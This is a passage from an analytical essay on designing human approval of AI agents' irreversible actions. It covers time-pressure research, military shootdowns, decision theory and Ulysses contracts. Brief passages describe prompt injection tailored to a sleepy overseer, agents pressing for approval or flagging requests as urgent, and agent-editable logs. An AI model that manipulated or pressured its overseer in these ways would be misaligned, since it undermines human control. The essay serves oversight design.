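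Misses increased more than false alarms did. This may be partly because a bag counted as safe if the participant ran out of time. An approval prompt that treats silence as consent causes misses in the same way.

Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the shorter time limit made people rely more on the aid. Their participants were slightly more accurate without it, so they had little reason to rely on it.

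### When haste increases reliance

Other experiments did find more reliance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was not.

A related experiment by Rice and Keller found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid alone. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), a follow-up, found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to see. Rieger and colleagues suggest that such studies imposed much tighter limits than theirs, perhaps leaving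 people little choice but to trust the aid. If so, the effect of a deadline depends on how it compares with the time needed to check the advice. A ten-minute deadline is far longer than a five-second one, but it is still too short for a test restore of a customer database, which can easily take an hour.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of people following bad advice. In its second experiment, 316 people spent twenty minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to lists of symptoms. Some saw a timer set to a recommended sixty seconds per puzzle, which turned red when time ran out. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60 percent of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20 percent and a wrong one in 20 percent. Some participants saw its advice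 at once, some after giving their own answer, and some not at all.

| | Accuracy, without / with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without / with timer | Wrong or inferior advice followed, without / with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

When advice was on screen from the start, the timer nearly halved the time people took and lowered their accuracy by only three points. Judged by accuracy alone, relying on the AI was a sensible response to time pressure, but people followed 59 percent of bad recommendations with the timer, up from 41 percent without it.

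An overseer's job is to catch the rare bad requests, so average accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose one request in a hundred is bad, and a deadline affects the overseer as the timer affected these participants. The share of bad requests the overseer catches would fall by almost a third, from 59 to 41 percent. Accuracy over all requests would fall by less than a fifth of a percentage point, so the company would be unlikely to notice.

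Time pressure can also make people rush later work that has no deadline. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without a timer, and after working with one they stayed fast when it was removed. An agent that marks many requests as urgent might therefore lead its overseer to rush the others too.

People find it hard to correct a machine even when they know its error rate. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. Its answers improved their accuracy most under the two-second limit, but on average they still did worse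 than the system alone, and its mistakes lowered their accuracy at every time limit. The faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants who doubted it could not look again. In an earlier version with easier faces, the same pattern was too weak to be statistically significant, which fits the idea that people rely on a machine mainly when they can't do the task well themselves.

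In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants detected fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave luggage screeners either 4.5 or 9 seconds. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that the shorter limit in that experiment hurt performance with or without an automated aid, and that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations.

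### When haste reduces reliance

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, used spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks to separate the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing an AI's suggestion. People followed the suggestion more often when they had longer to reconsider. Shortening the first period had no consistent effect, and people generally kept their first answers. This is likely because changing one's mind takes some effort, so people who run out of time keep the answer they have.

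The same thing happened to the essay writers who got a chatbot only for the last third of their ten minutes. Thirty-eight percent of them could not use it effectively.

Time pressure also limits the quality of the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency teams treating severe injuries, identifies a trade-off between giving a recommendation early and giving an accurate one. An agent that waits until it is sure the disk will fill can send a well-founded request with ten minutes left. A less certain warning an hour earlier would have been more useful because the overseer would have had time to test something.

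### Does judging first still help?

Some interfaces have people give their own answer before seeing the machine's, to reduce automation bias. In the alien puzzles, this still worked under time pressure. People who answered first followed 44 percent of the bad advice, against 59 percent for people who saw it immediately. They also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, about a third more, and the difference in accuracy between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, a tighter time limit made people less accurate if they saw the advice before inspecting the bag, but not if they saw it afterwards.

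Answering before seeing the AI's advice helps some people much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half of a session mostly did the same in the second. An exploratory analysis suggests that on hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised these people's accuracy from 55 to 70 percent. The other participants were about equally accurate either way, but took longer when they answered first.

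Precommitment also protects wrong first answers. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested an interface that showed the AI's verdict only when it contradicted the participant's. People who had been right rejected the AI's mistaken verdict in about 84 percent of cases, but people who had been wrong also rejected its correct verdict in about 41 percent. The experiment did not vary the deadline. If people with less time to reconsider are also less willing to change their answers, as Cao and colleagues' results suggest, a deadline would make people more likely to reject the AI's verdict, whether it was mistaken or correct.

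The essay experiment shows that the method fails when people have too little time. Working alone first and getting the chatbot late was as good as any other arrangement when people had thirty minutes, but the worst when they had ten. The alien puzzles took about a minute, so people could finish their own answer and still have time to compare it with the AI's. The councillors' essay task took about twenty minutes, so people with ten had neither a finished answer nor time to use the chatbot's help.

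The decision about the old tables resembles the councillors' task, because the overseer cannot test the backup, form a view and then assess the agent's case before the disk fills. But an overseer who tests the backup at six the evening before, and writes down what should happen to the old tables, has formed a view before the ten minutes begin at 02:10. The tendency to keep to a first answer when time is short then helps the overseer, provided the evening's answer was right.

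In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight of an automated system, people with only one available action decided faster and better than people with two, four or six. This is another reason not to offer the delete option on the overseer's phone at night.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Laboratory deadlines carry no real danger, and people under threat may behave differently. Salatino and colleagues came slightly closer to real conditions by giving 36 military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes. Participants felt less responsible under the shorter limit (70.8 out of 100, against 73.3) and when they had AI advice. The researchers take this as support for the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance, but they report no effect of the deadline on the decisions and did not measure how often people followed wrong advice.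 Official inquiries into real shootings provide better evidence of what happens to information when people are in danger and short of time.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Its route passed over the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry. Its report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compares the crew's recollections with the ship's recorded data.

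The ship's combat system, Aegis, detected the airliner soon after take-off, and the ship received the airliner's civilian identification code. A crew member also picked up a military code and linked it to an Iranian F-14 fighter. The inquiry thought this signal had probably come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport. Word spread through the control room that an F-14 was approaching.

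The airliner did not answer the ship's broadcast warnings. Crew members then told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, but the Aegis recordings show it climbing. The large screens in front of Rogers displayed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which appeared as a number on a separate small readout. Rogers authorised two missiles, and everyone on board the airliner died. He had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gun battle took up much of his attention during that time.

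Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only information. The report attributes the mistaken belief that the airliner was descending to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data by crew members who expected an attack and made the evidence fit one. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the findings as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, placed much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. He also wanted altitude added to the large screens.

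This was close to the reverse of automation bias, since the machine had the right answer and people relayed a wrong one. The deadline was harmful because it left Rogers no time to check a report from a crew he trusted. An overseer reading a two-sentence summary on a phone also depends on a relayed account, and would be better served by seeing the one fact that decides the matter, such as the time and result of the last test restore.

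### The Patriot shootings, 2003

In the second case, the machine was wrong and people accepted its answer. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them automatically and can fire at them with or without an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and it seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment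 had failed. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

The board found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, and the returning Tornado met them. The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and not prepared them to recognise false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

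On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That procedure might suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot units had nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

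More control alone would not have given the people who shot down the Tornado more than a minute to decide. They also had a strong reason not to wait, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. The overseer of the migration has no such reason, as long as the copying pauses while a deletion request is pending.

### Experts who decide quickly

Inquiries examine fast decisions that ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how often fast decisions go well. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein, with Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions. In more than 80 percent of them, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually goes with it. Commanders compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12 percent. Klein later described how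 experts quickly imagine carrying out the first plausible action and look for another only if they foresee a problem.

On this view, making a skilled person deliberate, or binding them to an answer they chose earlier, can discard the best judgement available. Few people would want a fire chief to list the alternatives while a roof is collapsing. But the interviews are better evidence of how the commanders made decisions than of how good those decisions were, since the commanders were recalling their own successes and failures.

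Klein later worked out the limits of the claim with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent decades studying errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that people can trust skilled intuition when the environment contains stable cues and the person has had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally don't. They also agree that a person's confidence doesn't prove skill.

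Most overseers of agents get poor feedback. If the overseer approves the deletion, the result looks the same at first whether the copy was sound or lacked a few thousand old orders, and the loss goes unnoticed until a customer asks about one of them weeks later. An unnecessary refusal is often just as hard to recognise afterwards. The cues are also not very stable, because companies keep replacing the models that drive their agents, and signs of trouble that an overseer learned from one model may not apply to the next.

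Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether experience helps in these conditions. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that passed all the checks the participant could run with a click. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

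Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects people fixed, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed about 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is what Klein would predict, because people get prompt feedback when they write programs and much less when they approve an agent's work.

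Feedback may help, at least briefly. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with silent defects rose from 28 to 51 percent in the second round, although practice could explain some of that. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The samples are small, but vigilance may lapse after a single uneventful success.

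Nobody in this experiment faced a tight deadline. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Making the repair must account for some of the difference, but the successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. The overseer at 02:10 has slightly less time in total than these participants needed for one short function.

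An overseer who has run databases for twenty years may still recognise at a glance why a disk is filling, and a rule that ignored that knowledge would waste it. But even an experienced overseer cannot tell from the wording of a request whether a particular copy is complete.

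## When binding beats deciding later

The case for binding rests on four premises: the later judgment will be worse in a way the overseer can foresee, the earlier judgment is better on the question at hand, little relevant news will arrive between the two, and the binding will hold. If all four are true, the overseer loses little by giving up the later choice and is protected from a predictable mistake. Poor judgment at 02:10 is not enough reason to decide at six in the evening, because the evening's decision could be even worse, or something could happen overnight that changes the right answer.

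### Good's theorem

The obvious objection to binding is that it throws information away, since an overseer who waits will usually know more. The statistician I. J. Good made this objection precise in 1967 by proving that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had reached the same result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931.

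Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the proof. Suppose a person must choose an act a, whose payoff a(h) depends on the state of the world h. Before choosing, the person can make an observation with several possible results p. Let Cr(h, p) be the probability the person now gives to h and p both being true. Then

Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h, p) a(h) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ Cr(h, p) a(h).

The left side is the expected payoff of observing first and then choosing the best act for each result, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing one act straight away. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who observes first can still choose the same act whatever the result.

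Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of an agent's requests are ruinous and that approving one of them loses 100 units. Approving any other request gains 1 unit, and refusing gains nothing. Without further information, approving a request is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02 units on average, so the overseer should refuse. Now suppose the overseer can check, with no loss, whether somebody has successfully restored the backup, and that somebody has done so for 90 percent of the good requests and 5 percent of the ruinous ones. Approval is then worth about 0.89 units on average if the restore has succeeded and about −15.4 if it has not. An ideal overseer approves only after a successful restore and gains about 0.78 units per request on average, compared with zero without the check.

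That overseer could look at the result at 02:10 and would not need a rule. Any argument for binding therefore has to start from some way real overseers differ from Good's ideal reasoner.

### How overseers depart from the ideal

Good's theorem covers only free observations, and Ahmed and Salow stress that a free observation must take no time and forfeit no opportunities, as well as require no money. At 02:10, a three-minute check uses up nearly a third of the time left. Thinking also takes effort. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes reasoners who use up resources with each piece of evidence they process and stop once they are sure enough. Two of them can receive the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one starts out closer to certainty and stops before the stronger evidence arrives. An overseer who already half expects the copy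 to be sound may likewise stop reading after the agent's opening sentence.

Good also assumed that people revise their beliefs correctly and know in advance that they will. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that extra information can do harm when people take signals at face value, forget things, indulge in wishful thinking, cling to their opinions or fail to imagine alternatives. A tired overseer could at once take "copy verified" as proof and forget that last month's backup failed.

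A third assumption is that the person who acts on the information wants the same things as the person who planned to collect it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this condition, called dynamic consistency, among the theorem's requirements, and the preference reversals that Strotz described violate it. In a small example from *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a principal receives about 0.71 if the person making the choice stays ignorant, but nothing if that person learns the facts, because they then pick something they like and the principal dislikes. The evening overseer is in the principal's position if the overseer at 02:10 mainly wants to go back to bed.

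Manipulation breaks a different assumption, that observing something doesn't change the facts that matter. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* notes that the guarantee fails in strategic settings for this reason. For example, an attacker might plant instructions in material the agent reads. If the attacker knows that a sleepy person will rule on the agent's request, they can tailor the request and its wording to that person, so keeping the decision open changes which requests arrive.

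Ahmed and Salow add a case in which even a careful reasoner should refuse to look. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance narrows its position to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the evidence favours "even", but 53 is odd. The same happens at every position. Someone offered 60-cent bets on odd and on even, each paying a dollar if it wins, will decline both without looking but buy the losing one after looking. The example depends on the disputed claim that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have received. Vague evidence probably harms overseers less often than missing evidence does.

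Their replacement for Good's advice is more useful to an overseer than the counterexample. They argue that a rational person will make an act depend on the true answer to a question whenever this is free, even if they never learn the answer. Someone could program a computer to place one bet if a coin has a certain composition and another if it doesn't, without finding out which is true. A trigger works the same way. If the database deletes a table only when its records show a successful restore, the deletion depends on the state of the backup, and no tired person has to interpret the records.

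### Whether the earlier judgment is better

At six in the evening the overseer is alert, has time to test the backup, and has no agent waiting for an answer. But a decision made then has to cover a class of requests nobody has seen yet, and it fixes its author's attitude to risk in place. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments and sort 125 actions by risk. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are a rough substitute for people, but teams of engineers also contain both temperaments. A rule about whether an action is "too risky" would therefore mostly reflect its author's temperament, unlike a rule about whether a restore has succeeded.

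In Yan's experiment, people who set rules beforehand blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who judged every action live (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rule-writers set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

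This is weaker evidence against deciding early than it looks, because the rule-writers left most decisions for later. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the actions back to them during the simulated day. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people approved 133 live, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but this didn't make people stricter. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several respects, so it's unclear why.

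So many people may have chosen "ask" because the categories were too broad. Spending, sending and deleting each covered some actions that the task required and some that went beyond it. A "never" rule for deletion would have blocked necessary work, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent delete too much. Even a clear-headed overseer has no good general answer to whether the agent may delete things. But the overseer can settle a narrower question in the evening, such as whether the agent may delete a table that existed before the run when nobody has restored the backup.

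### Whether the night brings relevant news

An overseer who binds themselves can't act on anything they learn later. Halac and Yared (2014), who study governments bound by fiscal rules, point out that a constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. The same is true of a database migration. But the overseer loses something only if new information would have reversed their decision, and most of what happens overnight has no bearing on whether the old tables are safe to delete.

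In the illustrative figures, about 16 percent of the requests without a successful restore are ruinous, and a ruinous request does a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if there is less than one ruinous request for every hundred good ones. To justify approval, new evidence would have to be about 19 times as likely to appear with a good request as with a ruinous one. An agent's assurance that the copy is complete falls far short of this, because an agent that has not noticed a fault will give much the same assurance as one whose copy succeeded.

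A filling disk makes the consequences of refusing worse, but it doesn't affect whether the records are safe. The overseer can foresee this problem and plan for the copying to pause. Word from a database engineer that a second complete backup exists could well be reason to change the answer. The overseer can allow for that by writing the condition as "at least one backup has been restored successfully" instead of naming a particular backup. A commitment also needs an escape clause for news that no one anticipated, such as a court order to erase certain records before morning.

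### Whether the binding will hold

A rule to ask the overseer first commits nobody to a decision, and neither does a refusal that the overseer can cancel with a tap. A commitment can also fail even when it is followed, if the party it is meant to restrain can meet its condition without serving its purpose. For example, if a rule allows deletion once the agent reports that the copy is complete, the overseer has committed to allowing deletion on the agent's report, whether or not the copy is complete.

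Iakovlev (2026) analyses this weakness in *Adversarial Elicitation*. A decision-maker relies on reports from an informed party who wants the same thing whatever the truth is, like a borrower who always wants a larger loan. If the decision-maker commits fully to a rule based on the reports, they can guarantee themselves only the payoff they would get without any reports, because the informed party can always send uninformative ones. Iakovlev shows that committing only partly can guarantee a higher payoff.

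In the simplest example, the borrower can send a low report or a high one. Half the time, the lender follows a fixed rule, which gives nothing for a low report and the full loan for a high one. The other half, the lender decides freely. A borrower will use both reports only if they pay equally well on average, so the free lender must offset the rule by giving the full loan for a low report and nothing for a high one. A sensible lender would do that only if each report revealed the borrower's true quality. Borrowers therefore reveal their quality in reverse, with good risks reporting "low" and bad risks reporting "high".

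Iakovlev treats the fixed rule as an automated system and the free decisions as human oversight, and concludes that each makes the other more useful. This is a serious argument against binding everything. But Iakovlev sets aside the possibility that every borrower sends the same report, which no such arrangement can prevent. The argument also requires the free decision-maker to draw exactly the right inference from each report, which is hard for an overseer at 02:10. A colleague who investigates a random sample of requests the next day fits that role better. The overnight rule itself is safer if its trigger is a fact that the agent cannot simply assert.

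### A worked calculation

The figures used for Good's theorem also allow a direct comparison between binding and live review. All the inputs are illustrative. The least arbitrary is the catch rate of 13.6 percent, which comes from Anthropic's paid testers. Suppose live reviewers also refuse 3 percent of good requests. If a policy approves a share g of good requests and a share b of ruinous ones, its average value per request is

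V = 0.98g − 2b,

where 0.98 is the frequency of good requests times their value of 1, and 2 is the frequency of ruinous ones times their cost of 100.

| Policy | Good requests approved | Ruinous requests approved | Value per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | −1.02 |
| Live review | 97% | 86.4% | −0.78 |
| Approve only after a successful restore | 90% | 5% | 0.78 |
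| Same rule, followed by live review | 87.3% | 4.3% | 0.77 |

Live review does better than approving everything but worse than refusing everything. It would need a catch rate of about 52 percent to match blanket refusal and about 92 percent to match the rule. The rule refuses more good requests than the reviewer, but each one loses only 1 unit, while stopping a ruinous request prevents a loss of 100.

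Adding a live reviewer to the rule helps only if the reviewer catches more than about 26 percent of the ruinous requests that get past the rule. The rule already stops 95 percent of ruinous requests, so the reviewer has few left to catch but still refuses 3 percent of the good ones. The remaining ruinous requests may be harder to spot than most because they come with a working backup. For example, an agent might ask to delete tables whose backup restores perfectly but is a week old.

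An overseer who doesn't quite trust the rule might keep it but decide later on the requests that fail it, reviewing them and approving the good ones. These requests are much more likely than usual to be ruinous, so the reviewer would have to catch about 95 percent of the ruinous ones for this to be worth the risk.

These results depend heavily on how well the condition screens out ruinous requests. The rule beats blanket refusal as long as fewer than about 44 percent of them satisfy the condition. If half do, the rule's value falls from 0.78 to about −0.12. In that case live review becomes valuable again, and even a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of ruinous requests raises the combined value to about −0.01. A condition could easily be this weak. The agent might restore a small, outdated backup because the rule demands a restore, or a backup might not protect against the harm, as when the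 agent sends customer records to the wrong company.

The case for the rule also depends on the assumed frequency of ruinous requests. If fewer than about one in 950 were ruinous, approving everything would be better than following the rule, because the harm from refusing good requests would outweigh the benefit of preventing disasters.

### Commitment and flexibility

The table compares a few fixed policies. An overseer also has to decide how much discretion to leave to a later self who is biased but better informed. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, solve this problem for a person who will divide a sum of money between spending now, c, and saving, k. Just before the choice, the person learns a "taste shock" θ, which measures how useful spending has become, for instance because the car has broken down. The shocks average 1. The later self, who makes the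 choice, maximises

θU(c) + βW(k),

where U and W are the satisfaction from spending and from saving, and β is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The earlier self wants to maximise the average of

θU(c) + W(k).

Both selves agree on how much the shock matters, but the later one gives too little weight to savings. The lower β is, the stronger the temptation to overspend. The earlier self cannot observe the shock and can only remove some options in advance.

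Suppose the shock is either an ordinary 0.8 or an urgent 1.6, with the urgent one occurring a quarter of the time so that the average is 1. The earlier self should remove all discretion if β is at or below the ratio of the two shocks, 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. Dividing the later self's utility by β shows why, and doesn't change its choices. When β is 0.5, a later self facing the ordinary shock maximises 1.6U(c) + W(k), so temptation leads it to spend what the earlier self would want spent in an urgent case. To make the urgent option unattractive on ordinary days, the earlier self would have to make it involve more spending than the urgency warrants, and Amador and colleagues prove that a single fixed plan is better.

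The weaker the temptation is relative to how much circumstances vary, the more discretion is worth leaving. If U and W are logarithmic, at any β above about 0.71 the earlier self can offer two plans, one suited to each shock, and rely on the later self to pick the right one. Between 0.5 and 0.71, the earlier self should still offer two plans but has to accept more spending than they would like. Similarly, an overseer who is only slightly too eager to approve can keep a choice between two well-separated options, such as pausing the run and deleting the temporary files, but an overseer who experiences every request at that hour as an emergency should have no choice.

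When shocks can take any value within a range, the best arrangement always includes a cap on spending. Near the top of the range, the later self wants to spend more than the earlier self would want even under the largest shock. No private information could justify that choice, so forbidding it removes no useful flexibility. Amador and colleagues show that the cap should also rule out some spending that a large enough shock would have justified. If shocks are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and β is 0.8, the later self's preferred spending becomes unjustifiable for shocks above 1.2, but the best cap binds for shocks above 1.0. Below the cap, the later self chooses freely. For many distributions of shocks, including this one, no more complicated rule does better than a cap.

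For an overseer, a cap could limit what they can approve at night. They could let the agent delete its own temporary files or compress old logs, but not approve anything that touches the original tables, whatever explanation comes with the request. But the proof requires the shocks to have an upper limit. Where extreme shocks are possible and common enough, full discretion can be best, so an overseer should hesitate to impose a cap if a rare emergency could be worse than anything the cap prevents.

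The dilemma exists only because the shock is private. Amador and colleagues note that if an outside party could verify the shock, the person could write a contract that depended on it, and so avoid the temptation without losing any flexibility. Ahmed and Salow's advice about conditional acts leads to the same conclusion. A monitoring system can record free disk space, the age of the latest backup and the result of a test restore. An overseer who writes a rule in terms of these facts need not choose between a rigid refusal and trusting their own judgment at night. They have to weigh the risk of temptation only against the value of information that no system can record, such as an experienced engineer's sense that something is wrong.

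The analogy with approvals is imperfect in several ways. The later self in the model knows the shock exactly and wants the wrong thing, whereas an overseer may want the right thing and not know whether the backup works. Most of the failures in Anthropic's experiment look more like missed dangers than temptation, and a parameter such as β doesn't describe those. Spending also varies smoothly, so a slightly wrong choice does slight harm, while deleting the only complete set of records is all or nothing. And no one in the model tries to talk the later self into spending. The value of 0.5 therefore can't be used to decide when a real overseer should give up discretion. The reasoning behind the cap is easier to apply to approvals, because it requires only a consistent bias in one direction and some requests that no plausible circumstance would justify. It also applies to disagreements between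 two people. Amador and colleagues use it for governments that overspend and children who would rather not study, and a company could use it for an overseer who is under pressure to finish on time.

### Conditions that favour binding

Irreversible actions are the best candidates for precommitment. An overseer who wrongly refuses to delete the old tables can delete them later, but one who wrongly approves cannot bring them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of a long-running agent, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also advises developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. That is reasonable for actions people can undo, but for ruinous ones the data take a long time to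 collect. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one request in 950 is ruinous, a company would need to see roughly 2,850 in a row without a disaster.

The overseer's bias, including its direction, should also be predictable. Someone who approves too readily when tired needs to commit in advance to refusing, while someone who panics and stops harmless work needs to commit to approving. If an overseer's mistakes go both ways and follow no pattern, a better prompt or a second reviewer is likely to help more than a rule that favors one decision.

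A checkable trigger lets an overseer bind themselves without ignoring the facts. In the worked calculation, the same rule is worth 0.78 or −0.12 depending on how many ruinous requests meet the trigger condition. The overseer should therefore test the condition on past incidents before relying on it. They should also keep evidence such as the restore log where the agent cannot change it, because a log the agent can edit is only another report from the agent.

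Binding is worth more when someone has a reason to press for approval. The pressure may come from an attacker, a manager who wants a migration finished, an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to its task, or the overseer's own interest in approving, which Mitchell and colleagues warn about. Once everyone knows that nobody can approve a deletion before morning, there is little point in waking the overseer to argue for it.

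Finally, waiting has to do little harm. The worked calculation counted a wrongful refusal only as a lost gain of 1 unit. If each one also caused damage, the rule would do better than approving everything only while that damage stayed below about 18 units, because the rule wrongly refuses nearly 10 percent of all requests. In the migration, waiting does little harm only if the copying can pause. Otherwise the overseer would also have to decide in the evening what else the agent may delete to make room.

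## Ulysses contracts and the authority of the earlier self

An overseer can meet all the conditions that favour binding and still face the question of whether an earlier instruction should override a later one. At 02:10 the overseer wants to approve the deletion, but eight hours earlier the same person gave the instruction to refuse it. Whoever enforces that instruction has to disobey a clear order from the overseer. This kind of arrangement is called a Ulysses contract, in which a person describes a future state and instructs others to disregard what the person wants while in it. Psychiatrists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about such contracts for decades, and the Netherlands has written them into law. Psychiatry offers the fullest arguments about authority and some evidence of how the contracts work.

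### The parts of the story

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. On the goddess Circe's advice, Ulysses has his crew plug their ears with beeswax before they tie him to the mast, and he orders them to ignore his pleas until the ship is out of range. The plan requires Ulysses to foresee the state he will be in, give a definite instruction, leave the ropes to people who can't hear the song, and set an end point.

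Ulysses had never heard the Sirens and relied on Circe's warning. An overseer supervising an overnight migration for the first time likewise has to rely on other people's incidents and on experiments like Anthropic's. Without a forecast of impaired judgment, the contract only takes away the right to change one's mind. Some writers have proposed Ulysses contracts in which recipients of animal organs would agree never to withdraw from infection controls. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects the comparison because these patients do not expect a period of impaired judgment.

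The instruction has to be definite enough for someone else to carry out. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) describes the crew as instruments of Ulysses's own will, because his orders leave them nothing to decide. "Nobody may delete a table that existed before six this evening" is similarly definite, whereas "Don't let me do anything risky tonight" would leave the recipient to decide what counts as risky.

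A colleague who must confirm every deletion, but who reads the same persuasive message from the agent, can be persuaded just as the overseer can, like a crewman without wax in his ears. A permission setting in the database blocks deletions whether the agent's argument is good or bad. Ulysses's crew were somewhere in between. They couldn't hear the Sirens, but they could see, and would have noticed if the ship had caught fire. The nearest equivalent is a colleague who sees the free disk space and the restore log but not the agent's explanation.

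The people who enforce a precommitment also need to know that they won't be punished for it. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Unbound: Constitutions as Constraints* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses's crew to ministers who obey their king by refusing commands that break his own fundamental laws. Spinoza adds that Ulysses thanked his men afterwards for defying his orders and threats. A junior engineer who ignores the overseer at 02:10 needs the same assurance, preferably in writing.

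The crew could untie Ulysses once the ship had passed the island, which they could judge without asking whether he had come to his senses. The overseer's lock could likewise end at nine in the morning, or as soon as a test restore succeeds. If release depended on the overseer sounding sensible, the colleague would have to weigh the same pleas they had been told to ignore.

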